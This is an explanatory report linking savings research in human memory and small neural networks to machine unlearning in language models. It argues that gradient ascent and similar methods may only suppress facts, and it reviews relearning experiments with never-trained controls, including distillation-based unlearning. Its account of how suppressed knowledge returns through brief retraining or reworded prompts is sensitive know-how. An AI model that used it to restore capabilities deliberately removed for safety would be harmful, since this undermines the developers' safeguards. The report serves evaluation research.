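# What classic savings research predicts about unlearning in large language models

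## What is savings, and what does it mean to unlearn something?

Savings is a measure of memory from experimental psychology. It is how much less time or practice someone needs to relearn something than to learn it for the first time. Hermann Ebbinghaus, a German psychologist, introduced the method behind it in 1885. Machine unlearning, a much newer practice, means changing a trained AI model so that it behaves as if it had never learned chosen data, such as personal records, copyrighted text or harmful instructions. Developers usually judge the result by asking the model about that data and checking that it no longer answers correctly.

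A language model that no longer answers a question may have lost the fact, or the fact may only have become less accessible. Zhou (2026) raises this issue at the start of *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*. Psychologists have long faced the same problem with people, who also fail to produce things they once learned. Their experiments give reasons to doubt that a failed test means the memory is gone, and they provide a better test.

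### Ebbinghaus's score

Ebbinghaus experimented on himself. He learned a list of nonsense syllables, let some time pass, learned the same list again, and counted the trials he needed each time, as MacLeod describes in *The Six R's of Remembering*. If he needed fewer the second time, some of the first learning had survived. The first learning took enough trials to leave plenty of room for a reduction. In a 2015 replication by Murre and Dros, whose data Crump Lab's *Memory I* replots, a row of 13 syllables took 30 to 32 attempts on average.

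The savings score expresses the reduction as a share of the original cost:

savings = (original cost − relearning cost) / original cost

Suppose a learner needs 20 trials to learn a list and 12 to relearn it. The score is (20 − 12) / 20 = 0.4, or 40% savings. A learner who needs all 20 trials again scores zero, and one who needs more than 20 scores below zero. The score does not depend on whether the learner remembers having seen the list, which is why MacLeod credits Ebbinghaus with the first implicit measure of memory, one that requires no awareness of the earlier event.

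The score can mislead, though, because a person may get better at the task between the two occasions. Maxcey, Shiffrin and colleagues (2021), in *Two case studies of very long-term retention*, report on a man who returned to a visual search task after 22 years. He did very well with the symbols he had trained on, but he also did better with new symbols than he had as a beginner, probably because he had learned how to do such tasks in general. A fall from 20 trials to 12 could include the same kind of improvement. To credit the fall to memory for the particular list, an experimenter has to know how many trials the same person would need on the same day to learn a new list of equal difficulty.

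### Savings without recall or recognition

Thomas Nelson, a psychologist at the University of Washington, built that comparison into a method he published in 1971. People learned number-noun pairs and came back weeks later for a recall test. Nelson then presented some of the pairs they had missed again unchanged, and rearranged the others so that each old number went with a different old noun. Both groups of pairs used old numbers and old nouns, but only the unchanged pairs contained an old *association*. If people learned those faster, some trace of the association itself had remained in memory.

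In 1978 Nelson applied the method to pairs that people could neither recall nor recognize, and he still found savings. This was surprising because earlier studies had suggested that recognition was the more sensitive test. But the design may have put the recognition test at a disadvantage, because participants had first learned the pairs by practising recall, and Nelson also used recall to measure savings.

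Groninger and Groninger (1980), in *A comparison of recognition and savings as retrieval measures*, repeated the experiment with the disadvantage reversed. Their 35 students learned 20 number-noun pairs by recognition, picking the right noun from five, and returned after two, three or four weeks. They then recalled fewer than 20% of the pairs and recognized only about one in seven of the rest. The experimenters re-paired roughly half of the missed items, gave the whole list a single study trial, and tested again. Of the pairs they had neither recalled nor recognized, the students now recalled 38.3% of the unchanged ones within eight seconds, compared with 25.3% of the re-paired ones. (This 13-point gap is a difference in accuracy after equal study, not a savings score in Ebbinghaus's sense.) On a recognition test after relearning, they scored 46.0% on the unchanged pairs and 33.7% on the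 re-paired ones. With unlimited time to recall, the recall gap shrank to seven points and only just reached statistical significance.

The recognition test may have been too hard to detect weak recognition. Students had to match 20 numbers to 20 nouns on a sheet, which is harder than choosing among five, and they might have recognized some of the "unrecognized" pairs on an easier test. The result would then show only that recognition was too weak for this test, not that there was none. That still would not explain why students relearned the unchanged pairs more readily.

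Relearning can detect memory that recognition misses. *Accuracy of Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments for Predicting Perceptual Identification and Relearning* (Nelson, Gerler and Narens, 1984) points out that a relearning test presents the answer, and so can add to whatever memory remains. Suppose that recall needs a strength of 10, that a neglected pair has faded to 6, and that one study trial adds 5. Before the trial, the person can recall neither the old pair nor a new one. Afterward they can recall the old pair, which is now at 11, but not the new one, which is only at 5. The Groningen data are consistent with this explanation, because pairs that students had recognized but not recalled, presumably the stronger ones, gained far more than pairs they had not recognized (60.0% against 27.3%).

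Groninger and Groninger also suggest a different mechanism. A student might have learned 49–MONEY by thinking of the gold rush of 1849. Weeks later, the number alone no longer reminds the student of the gold rush, but seeing 49 and MONEY together does, and the student can use the old association again. On this account, part of the memory was intact but inaccessible, rather than the whole memory having weakened.

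Maxcey and colleagues report the longest interval on record, 67 years. One of them, Richard Atkinson, had memorized sequences of adjectives for his doctoral experiments in the 1950s. When he relearned the words, he did better with their original order than with a scrambled order, averaging 2.9 correct anticipations against 1.6. He reported no awareness that the words came from his dissertation. The data come from one man and two short lists, and Maxcey and colleagues call them anecdotal.

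### Available and accessible memories

Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, tested the idea that a memory can be intact but out of reach. They called a memory *available* if it is still in storage, and *accessible* if the person can retrieve it under the conditions of the test. A failed recall test does not show whether the memory is unavailable or only inaccessible. To show the difference, an experimenter has to keep everything the same until recall and then vary only the conditions of retrieval.

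They did this with 929 high-school students, who heard a list of 12, 24 or 48 words once. Each word or small group of words followed the name of its category, as in "weapons—bomb, cannon". Half the students then wrote down the words they could remember on blank lines, while the other half did so with the category names in front of them. The names helped most on the list of 48 words from 48 categories, where students who had them recalled an average of 19.8 more words, or 126% more. Since both groups had heard the same list in the same way, many of the words that students without the names left out must still have been in their memory.

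Guessing could also explain the benefit, since a student who reads "weapons" may write "bomb" without remembering it. Tulving and Pearlstone used published free-association norms to estimate the effect of guessing. Even on the list where cues produced the smallest reliable benefit, guessing would account for about 0.16 of a word, less than a tenth of the benefit.

A retrieval cue can be much less specific than a category name. The textbook *Learning and memory* (Anderson, 2000) describes how memories become tied to the circumstances of learning, such as the room or the learner's mood, so a person may lose access to them when those circumstances change. Some theorists have gone further and proposed that slow changes in context are the real cause of gradual forgetting.

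### What a language model learns, and how developers try to remove it

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of text from the text before it. Its predictions depend on its *weights*, often billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. During training, a procedure compares each prediction with the text that followed, works out how a small change in each weight would have made that text more probable, and adjusts the weights accordingly. *Fine-tuning* continues this process on a smaller, chosen body of text after the main training.

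Zhou describes a fact as a link from an entity and a relation to an answer, such as from "Australia" and "capital" to "Canberra". A large language model holds that link only in the sense that its weights together make "Canberra" probable after the right question. Nobody entered the fact separately, and the same weights also help produce many other answers. The model therefore has no single entry to delete, and a change that removes one fact can damage others.

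Unlearning therefore uses two sets of data. The *forget set* contains what the model should lose, and the *retain set* contains data on which its performance should stay the same. TOFU, a widely used benchmark, consists of 4,000 question-answer pairs about 200 fictitious authors. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which a model trained on all 200 authors has to unlearn 10 and keep the other 190.

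Unlearning succeeds if it leaves the model as it would have been without training on the forget set. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) states this standard formally. Let A be the training procedure, D the full data, D_f the forget set and D_r everything else. Ordinary training produces A(D), and unlearning should turn A(D) into something as close as possible to A(D_r), the model the same procedure would have produced without the forget set. Retraining from scratch on D_r meets the standard by construction, because data left out of training cannot shape the weights. A retrained model might still answer some questions about the forget set correctly. For example, it might guess an author's native language from their city of birth, and a successfully unlearned model should guess just as well.

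Retraining a large model for every deletion request costs too much. Developers instead use shortcuts that adjust the trained model, and the two most common work on its outputs.

*Gradient ascent* raises the model's loss on the forget set, whereas ordinary training lowers it. The loss is high when the model gives the correct text a low probability. Because raising it easily harms everything else the model has learned, many versions add a second term that rewards normal performance on the retain set.

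*Negative preference optimization*, or NPO, adapts a technique that trains models on pairs of better and worse responses. NPO uses only the worse responses, which here are the forget-set answers, and its loss penalizes the model for assigning them high probability. Here too, developers can add a term that preserves performance on the retain set.

Neither objective measures whether a fact has left the weights. Each one is satisfied when the answer becomes improbable, and a model can reach that point in more than one way. *Suppression* makes stored knowledge hard to elicit. *Erasure* leaves nothing that would give the model an advantage in relearning over one that never had the knowledge. (A separate family of methods, of which representation misdirection is the best known, trains on the model's internal activations instead of only its outputs.)

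### Three predictions

A *relearning test* can distinguish suppression from erasure by briefly training the unlearned model and measuring how quickly and how fully the forgotten knowledge returns. The return alone is weak evidence of suppression, because any capable model will learn facts it is taught. Xu and colleagues call forgetting reversible when a short retraining almost restores the original performance, but one of their retraining sources is the forget set itself, which contains those facts. Just as Nelson needed re-paired items, the test needs a *never-trained control*, a comparable model that never saw the forgotten facts and gets the same retraining.

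The control also provides a baseline for Ebbinghaus's formula. It is hard to measure how much training a model originally needed to learn a fact scattered through an enormous corpus, so the formula uses the amount the control needs instead. If the control needs 50 training updates to reach a chosen accuracy and the unlearned model needs 30, savings are (50 − 30) / 50, again 40%.

If current methods mostly suppress, and if models resemble the earlier learners closely enough, three things should follow.

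*Fast relearning.* When an unlearned model and a control that never trained on the forgotten facts receive the same training on them, the unlearned model will reach a given accuracy in fewer updates. This is Ebbinghaus's result with Nelson's control added. The prediction fails if the unlearned model needs at least as many updates as the control in a comparison precise enough to detect a modest difference.

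*Recovery of unshown facts.* When retraining covers only some of the unlearned facts, accuracy will also rise on *unshown facts*, which are absent from the retraining data and can't be guessed from it, and it will rise more than in the control. The precedent comes from small neural networks of the 1980s, in which retraining on some old items brought back others. Finding no improvement on the unshown facts, or the same improvement in the control, would refute this prediction. An equal rise in both models would be generalization, so only the unlearned model's extra improvement counts as recovery.

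*Return in a changed context.* With the weights unchanged, changing a question's wording, language or surrounding text will bring back answers that the unlearned model previously failed to give, and will do so more often than in a control given the same prompts. This prediction is modeled on Tulving and Pearlstone's use of category names as cues. It would be refuted if an unlearned model did no better than the control in any context, including contexts close to those in which it first learned the facts. Any refutation would be provisional, because no experimenter can try every context. Tulving and Pearlstone's students with blank sheets would also have seemed to have lost the words if nobody had shown them the category names.

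## Why does retraining a network on some old items bring back others?

The prediction that facts left out of retraining will also return comes from experiments on artificial neural networks, which include language models. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski described a small network that had learned to match 20 written words with their meanings. They damaged it and retrained it on 18 of the words, and it also improved on the two they had left out. In *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, Hinton and Plaut (1987) found the same effect with unrelated associations and explained why it happens.

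### A hundred random associations

Their network had 10 input units, 100 hidden units and 10 output units. Each unit sends a number to every unit in the next layer, multiplied by the weight of the connection. The network had to learn 100 associations, each pairing an input string of ten 0s and 1s with an output string of the same length. Hinton and Plaut picked the strings at random, so no rule connected the associations.

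After 1,300 sweeps through the whole set, the network had learned all 100 associations perfectly. Hinton and Plaut then trained it on 5 new random associations for 400 sweeps, with no practice on the old ones, and its performance on the old ones got worse. When they retrained it on 50 of the original 100, the other 50 improved almost as much as the retrained ones in the early sweeps. This was still true when they retrained only 10 and left out 90.

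Their explanation is that the network stores each association across many connections, which also help to store other associations. Learning the five new pairs moves the weights away from the values that suited the old hundred. Retraining on some of the hundred pushes all the weights back toward those values, which also improves recall of the old associations left out of the retraining.

Hinton and Plaut wanted to use the effect, so they gave every connection two weights, a slow one for lasting knowledge and a fast one that decays toward zero by 1% after each update. A little retraining would set the fast weights to cancel the recent disturbance, bringing the old associations back for a while without permanently harming the new ones. They compare this to correcting blurred photographs. Someone who knows what one scene looks like in focus can use a blurred picture of it to work out how to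 sharpen every other picture from the same camera. Their analysis of the effect applies equally to a network with one ordinary weight per connection.

### Two lines in weight space

Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and one output, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where w₁ and w₂ are its weights. It has to produce 3 for the input (1, 0) and 5 for the input (1, 1). The first association requires w₁ = 3, and the second requires w₁ + w₂ = 5. On a graph with w₁ on one axis and w₂ on the other, each requirement is a straight line. Any point on a line satisfies that association, and only the crossing point, (3, 2), satisfies both.

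Suppose something moves the weights a fixed distance from (3, 2) in a random direction, so that they land on a circle around it. A little retraining on the first association then moves them straight toward its line, which changes only w₁. If the weights have landed at (4, 3), the outputs are 4 and 7, which are both too high, so lowering w₁ improves both. If they have landed at (3.2, 0.6), which is just as far from the crossing point, the outputs are 3.2 and 3.8. The first is too high and the second too low, so lowering w₁ improves the first but makes the second worse.

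The two lines divide the circle into two large arcs and two small ones. Retraining on one association helps the other if it starts anywhere on a large arc and harms the other if it starts on a small arc. The lines in this example cross at 45 degrees, so the small arcs make up a quarter of the circle, and after a random push, retraining has a three-in-four chance of helping.

The argument holds for a circle of any size. Hinton and Plaut at first supposed that the weights needed to stay near the old solution, but the argument instead requires every direction of displacement to be equally likely. The angle between the lines does matter, because if they cross at right angles, moving the weights toward one line doesn't change their distance from the other.

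The benefit also fades as retraining goes on. Each point on the circle moves toward the first line in proportion to its distance from that line, so the circle flattens into an ellipse with its long axis along the line. A growing share of the ellipse lies in the small arcs, where further retraining does harm.

### How much one association helps another

Hinton and Plaut measure the effect by comparing how much an association B improves from retraining on a different association A with how much it improves from retraining on B itself. For very small steps of equal length, the ratio of the first improvement to the second is the cosine of the angle between the direction that reduces A's error fastest and the one that reduces B's error fastest.

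Let aᵢ and bᵢ be the values of input unit i in the two associations, and gᵢ the random amount by which forgetting has changed that unit's weight. In a network with one linear output and no hidden units, the output for A is then off by Σaᵢgᵢ, and the cosine is

cos θ = [Σaᵢbᵢ / √(Σaᵢ² · Σbᵢ²)] × [(Σaᵢgᵢ)(Σbᵢgᵢ) / (|Σaᵢgᵢ| · |Σbᵢgᵢ|)]

The left-hand factor measures how much the two inputs overlap. The right-hand factor is 1 if both outputs are wrong in the same direction and −1 if they are wrong in opposite directions.

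When the inputs are all 0s and 1s, Hinton and Plaut estimate the average as

expected cos θ = n_ab² / (n_a · n_b)

where n_a and n_b count the units that are on in A and in B, and n_ab counts those that are on in both. The overlap appears squared because shared units do two things. They make the two errors likely to point the same way, and they carry the correction from one association to the other. If each unit is on half the time, a quarter of the units will on average be on in both, and the expected cosine is (1/4)² / (1/2 × 1/2) = 0.25.

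A quarter sounds small, but the contributions add up. Suppose the network retrains on 50 of 100 associations. An association it leaves out gets 0.25 from each of the 50, or 12.5 in all. One that it retrains gets 1 from its own practice and 0.25 from each of the other 49, or 13.25. The ratio is

(50 × 0.25) / (1 + 49 × 0.25) ≈ 0.94

Simulations of networks without hidden units agreed well with this figure. For 10 retrained associations the same formula gives 2.5 / 3.25, or about 0.77.

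These values depend heavily on the inputs being 0s and 1s. If the input values are instead −1 and 1 equally often, they average zero, and two long random input patterns are nearly at right angles. The expected transfer between a single pair then falls as 1/n, where n is the number of input units. Larger networks can make up for the smaller transfer per pair because they can hold more associations. The ratio is about a third both with 100 inputs and 50 of 100 associations retrained, and with 1,000 inputs and 500 of 1,000 retrained.

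With inputs of 0s and 1s, a slight rise in all the weights raises the output for every association. The errors are all in the same direction, so practice on any association helps correct the rest. This is a *shared displacement*. With inputs that average zero, the same rise in the weights increases some outputs and decreases others, so practice on one association does much less for any other.

### Relearning to the end

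Hinton and Plaut's formula covers only the first moments of retraining. Stone and Jupp (2007), in *Free-Lunch Learning*, worked out what happens when a network fully relearns part of its material. Their network has n weights leading to one linear output. It learns two sets of associations, A₁ with n₁ items and A₂ with n₂, where n₁ + n₂ ≤ n. They simulate forgetting by adding random noise to the weights, with every direction equally likely. The network then relearns A₂ alone, and δ is how much the squared error on A₁ falls.

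They prove that the probability of a positive δ is always greater than one half. This probability averages 0.68 in a network with two weights and one association in each set, and it approaches 1 as the network grows, provided that n₁ and n₂ remain fixed fractions of n.

The expected size of the effect per item in A₁ is

E[δ/n₁] = (n₂/n²) · E[‖x‖²] · E[‖v‖²]

where ‖x‖ is the length of an input vector and ‖v‖ the distance that forgetting has moved the weights. If each input value has variance 1 and forgetting moves the weights a distance of 1, this simplifies to

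E[δ/n₁] = n₂/n

On that scale a forgotten item starts with an average squared error of 1, so n₂/n is also the fraction of the error that relearning removes. This is because relearning A₂ cancels the part of the displacement that affects A₂'s answers, which lies in n₂ of the n possible dimensions. A random displacement has on average n₂/n of its squared length in those dimensions, and removing that part reduces the error on A₁ too. The result also fits Hinton and Plaut's 1/n for inputs that average zero, since each of the n₂ relearned items contributes about 1/n.

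In 1,000 simulated runs with half the material relearned, recovery averaged about 0.5 for networks with 2 weights and for networks with 100, as the formula predicts. Results for the small networks varied widely, and relearning one association often made the other worse. Nearly all the results for the larger networks were close to 0.5.

The formula divides by the number of weights, so spare weights reduce the effect. If a network with 100 weights relearns 90 of its 100 associations, the expected recovery on each of the other 10 is 0.90. With 1,000 weights, it is 0.09. Stone and Jupp saw this as a possible reason for the brain to prune idle connections. For a language model with billions of weights, the formula would predict almost no recovery after retraining on a few hundred facts.

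The theorems assume that the network is linear and that forgetting is random, and these assumptions may not hold elsewhere. Stone and Jupp point out that linear networks approximate many nonlinear ones, but concede that the results may not apply to others. If forgetting is not random, the result can reverse. In *Falling towards Forgetfulness*, Stone and Jupp (2008) considered a network that forgets because all its weights shrink toward zero by the same proportion. Relearning some associations then makes the others worse on average.

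Suppose shrinkage leaves an unpractised item with an error of 1, and relearning the other items shifts its output by 0.2. Nothing links the shift to the item's own target, so it is equally likely to reduce or increase the error. The squared error becomes either 0.64 or 1.44, an average of 1.04, which is above the original 1. Random noise is different because when it pushes one output too high, it tends to push others too high as well.

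Unlike random noise or uniform shrinkage, unlearning moves the weights in directions that developers choose because they damage particular answers. Whether relearning some of those answers helps the others, and by how much, therefore depends on how the unlearning method moved the weights. The theorems do not settle that question.

### Recovery or generalization?

Atkins and Murre (1998) argued in *Recovery of unrehearsed items in connectionist models* that earlier explanations of the effect had not separated recovery from generalization, the improvement that would have happened without the original learning.

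Hinton and Plaut used random strings, so the network could not have learned a rule from the practised pairs that also applied to the others. A cruder kind of generalization is still possible. After 400 sweeps on five new pairs, the network may have been biased toward the output units that those pairs use most. Practice on almost any varied set of pairs would correct that bias and reduce the average error, even on pairs the network had never learned.

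Atkins and Murre studied three-layer networks and measured how similar the weights as a whole were to their values just after the original learning. Recovery occurred without generalization in networks with hidden units, but not in networks without them. When Atkins and Murre varied the conditions of learning, the amount of recovery changed along with how far the weights moved back toward their old values. This supports Hinton and Plaut's explanation more directly than the error curves do, because it tracks the weight movement that the explanation relies on.

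Stone and Jupp's network has no hidden units either, yet they too maintain that their effect is not generalization. They argue this from the number of weights relative to the number of items. If the items far outnumber the weights and all follow roughly the same rule, learning A₂ is enough to determine the weights, and performance on A₁ improves even if the network has never seen it. If there are at least as many weights as items, many settings of the weights fit A₂ perfectly, and most of them give wrong answers on A₁. Relearning A₂ then brings A₁ back only because earlier learning left the weights near a setting that fits both.

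Stone and Jupp also compare relearning A₂ with learning an entirely new set, A₃, of the same size. They prove that, on average, learning A₃ helps recover A₁ no more than relearning A₂ does. But learning A₃ may still help somewhat, and Harvey and Stone (1995) had found in *Unicycling Helps Your French* that it often does.

Harvey and Stone used Hinton and Plaut's 10-100-10 network and 100 random associations. They disturbed the weights, either by training on 5 new pairs or by adding random noise of about the same size, and then trained the network on another 5 new pairs. They ran this 380 times with each kind of disturbance, testing the original 100 associations throughout. After one sweep through the second set of new pairs, performance on the original associations had improved in 241 of the 380 runs disturbed by training (63.4%) and 248 of the 380 disturbed by noise (65.3%). After five sweeps,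 fewer than half of the runs disturbed by training were still better than at the start, while a majority of those disturbed by noise were still better after 50.

The explanation is again geometric. Forgetting leaves the weights somewhere on a sphere around the old solution, and training on an unrelated task pulls them toward that task's solution. If the straight path there passes through the sphere, the weights at first get closer to the old solution. Suppose the new solution lies 1.41 times as far from the old one as the sphere's radius. The path then passes through the interior from three-quarters of the possible starting points in two dimensions, about 85% in three, and almost all in many dimensions. Real training rarely follows a straight line, and the observed effect was weaker than this argument predicts. Harvey and Stone also report how many runs improved, but not by how much. Hinton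 suggested to them that the new training might just be making the network's outputs less extreme, which can reduce the average error without restoring any particular association.

If the geometric account is right, the improvement depends on the earlier learning but not on the content of the new training. Comparing the network with one that was never trained on the items would therefore not reveal the cause. To show that practice on *related* old items brings back the others, an experimenter also has to take the same network after forgetting, retrain it on unrelated material, and show that the other items recover less.

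In some versions of the original experiment, the recovery of items left out of retraining seems to depend on what the items have in common. cybertronai's *Grapheme-sememe synthetic word reading*, an informal online reconstruction of Hinton and Sejnowski's 1986 study, teaches 20 words to a network with 30 inputs, 20 hidden units and 30 outputs. It then permanently sets half the network's weights to zero and retrains the network on 18 of the words. Over 30 runs, the share of correct output values for the other two words rose from 80.5% to 82.5% on average, but individual runs ranged from a loss of 10 points to a gain of 15. With four times as much retraining, the two words lost about 5 points on average. They did not recover when the words' meanings were independent of one another.

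One reason given in the reconstruction for its weak result is that the network was trained with backpropagation, which Hinton and Sejnowski did not use. But Hinton and Plaut also used backpropagation and found strong transfer between unrelated items. The difference in damage may matter more. Weights that have to stay at zero cannot return to their old values, so retraining cannot undo the displacement as it could in Hinton and Plaut's 1987 experiment. The remaining benefit comes mostly from relearning features that the words share, which is closer to generalization than to recovery.

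### Tests in people

Hinton and Plaut predicted that if people learn two unrelated sets of associations together, and the brain uses the same units for both, relearning one set should substantially improve the other. They knew of no well-controlled human studies of this effect, and they expected two difficulties in testing for it. With enough practice, a network tends to use separate units for unrelated items. Even if the unpractised items get stronger, the freshly practised answers may come to mind first and hide the improvement.

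Stone, Hunkin and Hornby tested the idea in 2001 with a computer keyboard whose letters they had rearranged. Participants learned the layout and, after a period of forgetting, relearned some of the positions. Their memory for the other positions also improved. Recovery was smaller in the control condition, which Stone and Jupp liken to learning a new set of associations. Some of the improvement could still have come from elimination, because each relearned letter leaves one fewer possible position for the others.

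In other research, by contrast, people who saw part of a list they had learned often recalled *less* of the rest, an effect known as part-set cueing inhibition. However, Stone and Jupp cite an experiment in which people recalled a row of words better when the cue words were in their original positions than when they were elsewhere. This effect of position fits the keyboard result, but nothing in the simple network models corresponds to it.

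Experiments on directed forgetting come closer to unlearning, because participants try to forget. They study a list, are told to forget it, and then study another. In *Part-list reexposure and release of retrieval inhibition*, seeing at least half of the first list again reduced the forgetting, but seeing a quarter of it did not. Only the items that participants saw again appeared to benefit, whereas the network account predicts that the others would too.

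In *Reinstating memories' temporal context at encoding causes Sisyphus-like memory rejuvenation*, Bäuml, Meixensperger and Hirsch (2025) ran two experiments with 1,216 participants. According to Live Science's *'Time travel' memory hack rejuvenates memories, study finds*, three groups were tested on the material after four hours, a day or a week. Looking at some of the material again helped restore their recall, and so did remembering their thoughts and feelings from the original session. Because the second method worked without showing participants any of the material, the experiments may be better evidence for the effect of returning to an old context than for connections that many memories share.

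The most direct challenge to the keyboard study came from Atkins (2001), who contrasted two kinds of memory model in *What happens when we relearn part of what we previously knew*. *Optimization* models, such as multilayer networks, adjust their weights to perform well on a whole set of items, and they predict that relearning some items will help the others. *Additive* models store each item separately on top of what is already there. The four that Atkins tested (a Hebbian network, CHARM, MINERVA 2 and SAM) predict that relearning some items will harm the rest. His new study broadly supported the additive models. Stone and Jupp suggest that results differ across studies because the materials and procedures vary so much, and because some studies measure recall while others measure recognition.

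Atkins's evidence counts against multilayer networks as models of human memory, but it does not weaken the prediction for language models in the same way. A language model is a multilayer network that learns by optimization, so in his terms relearning some old items should help it recover others, even if the same is not true of people.

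## Do language models relearn forgotten facts faster than new ones?

The few experiments that include a never-trained control support the first prediction, that an unlearned model will relearn faster than the control. But the experiments on deliberate unlearning tested broad abilities, such as predicting Korean text, rather than single facts. In the most careful experiment on single facts, the model forgot them through ordinary training, not deliberate unlearning.

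### Why speed alone proves little

A capable model learns most things quickly. When Zhou taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model invented facts, the median fact took fewer than about four updates to learn.

An untrained network is also a poor baseline, because earlier training can speed up learning of a skill the model has never practised. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained chess models on whole games but never trained them to predict a reply to check. When they later added those replies to the training, their most advanced models reached a set level of skill with less than 1% of the data that an untrained model of the same size needed, or 3.1–7.5% counting some warm-up training. Measured against the untrained model, that is a savings of over 90% by Ebbinghaus's formula, even though the models had picked up most of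 the skill from the rest of the games and had never practised it directly.

Marosi and Antal also taught the models a scrambled rule, in which a fixed permutation replaced each correct reply with another move. Untrained models learned the real and scrambled rules about equally fast, but the chess models needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data for the scrambled rule as for the real one. Their head start was largely specific to real chess. A control model that was never trained on the forgotten facts needs the same general training as the unlearned model, or it will look slow for reasons unrelated to those facts.

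The form of the retraining text matters too. Yoon and colleagues found that text with the same sentence structure as the forgotten material restored almost all of it within about 24 steps, while text resembling the test questions had a much weaker effect. A control model that was never trained on that sentence structure could learn the facts more slowly than the unlearned model for that reason alone.

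An unlearned model may also still be partly right. If it ranks the correct answer a close second, it fails a right-or-wrong test, as would a model that was never trained on the fact, but it needs only a little more training to pass.

### Output residue and learned features

The short derivation below is original to this report. It shows where savings on the retrained facts can come from in a simple case.

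Suppose a model computes each output as a weighted sum of features, and training changes the weights w but not the features. Let each row of a matrix X list the features of one retrained fact, and let y hold the correct outputs. The model's outputs are then Xw, and its errors are e = Xw − y. With squared loss, ½‖e‖², training in very small steps moves the weights according to

dw/dt = −Xᵀe

The errors change only because the weights do, so

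de/dt = X(dw/dt) = −XXᵀe

The equation no longer contains the weights. If two models have the same features and the same outputs on the retrained facts, they start with the same e, and it changes in the same way during retraining, even if their weights are very different. This also holds for other losses that depend only on the outputs, but not for training with weight decay, which shrinks the weights directly.

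In this simple case, then, an unlearned model can relearn faster than the control only if its outputs or its features differ from the control's at the start. A difference in outputs is an *output residue*, and it can be too small to change any answer from wrong to right. A difference in *learned features* can make the same training step correct more of the error. (The argument covers only the facts in the retraining data. Differences in weights that don't affect those facts may still affect others.)

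For a single fact whose features have squared length s, the error falls from its starting value e₀ as e₀ · exp(−st). Suppose the model's answer counts as correct once the error is below 0.5:

| Model | Starting error | s | Time to a correct answer | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never-trained control | 1.0 | 1 | 0.69 | – |
| Output residue only | 0.8 | 1 | 0.47 | 32% |
| Learned features only | 1.0 | 2 | 0.35 | 50% |
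| Answer pushed below the control's level | 1.5 | 1 | 1.10 | −58% |
| Answer pushed down, learned features intact | 1.5 | 2 | 0.55 | 21% |

All five models answer wrongly at the start. The last two rows matter for unlearning because gradient ascent can make an answer less probable than it would be in a model that was never trained on it. Relearning then has to raise the probability back to that level before the model can benefit from its features, so its savings understate how much it has retained.

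The derivation assumes fixed features, so it does not strictly apply to a language model, whose features change during training. The nearest equivalent of X is a table of how strongly each output responds to each weight, and this table changes as the weights change. "Learned features" must therefore include anything in the network that makes its outputs respond faster to retraining.

Both kinds of trace survive in language models. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?*, O'Neill (2026) trained a model on one new fact after another and tracked the log-probability of a sentence stating each fact. The model later failed every test question about some facts it had learned from repeated statements, but the sentences stating those facts kept about 69% of their original gain in log-probability. Among 54 failed examples, 68.8% of the answers gave the newest fact instead.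 The old answer was still much more probable than before the model learned it, but a newer answer had become even more probable.

A model's learned features can outlast the behavior they support. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on an artificial grammar in which each symbol can expand in several equivalent ways. They then continued training on text that used only some of these expansions (half of them, in one experiment). The models soon stopped producing the missing expansions, but they still treated one as equivalent to the others when it appeared in a prompt, and they kept this ability for orders of magnitude more training. Halving the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, doubles the time it takes to suppress the behavior but quadruples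 the time it takes to lose the features. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) similarly distinguishes a loss of access shared by all old facts from a slower erosion specific to each one.

### Matching a model that never learned

If two models' outputs match, the derivation implies that any savings must come from their features. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) came close to testing this case in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They first trained a *reference* model with an ability it would later have to lose, and an *oracle* model that never learned that ability.

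In their language experiment, both models had 100 million weights. The reference model trained on a billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English and a billion of Korean, while the oracle trained on a billion tokens of English alone. In their arithmetic experiment, both models had 300 million weights. The reference model learned addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, while the oracle trained on extra English text in place of the multiplication and division problems.

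Lee and colleagues then trained the reference model to imitate the oracle on all the material, including the Korean text or the multiplication and division problems. This is called distillation, and the model that imitates is the student. The training minimized the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one model's predicted probabilities are from another's and is zero when they agree exactly. Lee and colleagues also trained a new student, with random starting weights, in the same way. In both experiments the divergence fell close to zero. This is a much stricter match than equal accuracy because the probabilities of wrong answers must also be close.

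Finally, Lee and colleagues trained both students and the oracle on the forgotten material for 500 steps (about 8 million tokens in the language experiment and 2 million in the arithmetic one). They tried ten learning rates, from 0.000001 to 0.001, and at each point in training compared the models using the best rate for each. The student that had once been the reference model relearned quickly. The student with random starting weights relearned slowly, at about the same pace as the oracle. This pattern held at every learning rate. They plotted the results as learning curves and did not calculate a savings score.

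The random-start student, which served as a control, had nearly the same outputs as the former reference model and had gone through the same imitation training, so neither similarity can easily explain why the reference model relearned faster. Most likely, the reference model kept useful features for Korean or multiplication when it learned to imitate the oracle.

The match was not exact, though, and small differences in probability could have given the former reference model a head start. In the language experiment, that model had also trained on twice as much text as the oracle before the imitation began. No control had learned a different second language, so it is hard to tell how much of the advantage came from Korean and how much from broader training. Korean and multiplication also rely on many features shared across many examples, so the result may not carry over to a single fact.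 *Lost but not erased* (2026) reports a relearning advantage for a forgotten language in neural speech models, but that result may not carry over to a single fact either.

Lee and colleagues also tested deliberate unlearning. One method was gradient ascent with an added retain-set term, and another pushed the model's predictions on the forget set toward equal probabilities for every token. In the arithmetic experiment, ten updates with the equal-probability method cut accuracy on multiplication and division from 87% to about 1%, while accuracy on addition and subtraction fell from 88% to 80%. Models unlearned with either method relearned quickly. New networks trained only to imitate those models relearned much more slowly, in some cases at nearly the oracle's pace. Lee and colleagues based an unlearning method on this difference.

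The reference model had spent a thousand steps learning arithmetic, so ten updates are unlikely to have removed all the features it had learned. Gradient ascent also produced the deficit in the last two rows of the table. It raised the loss on Korean from 3.5 to about 35, far above the 12.4 that the equal-probability method produced. Even so, the model relearned quickly, which is hard to explain by an advantage left over in its outputs.

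### Savings for a single fact

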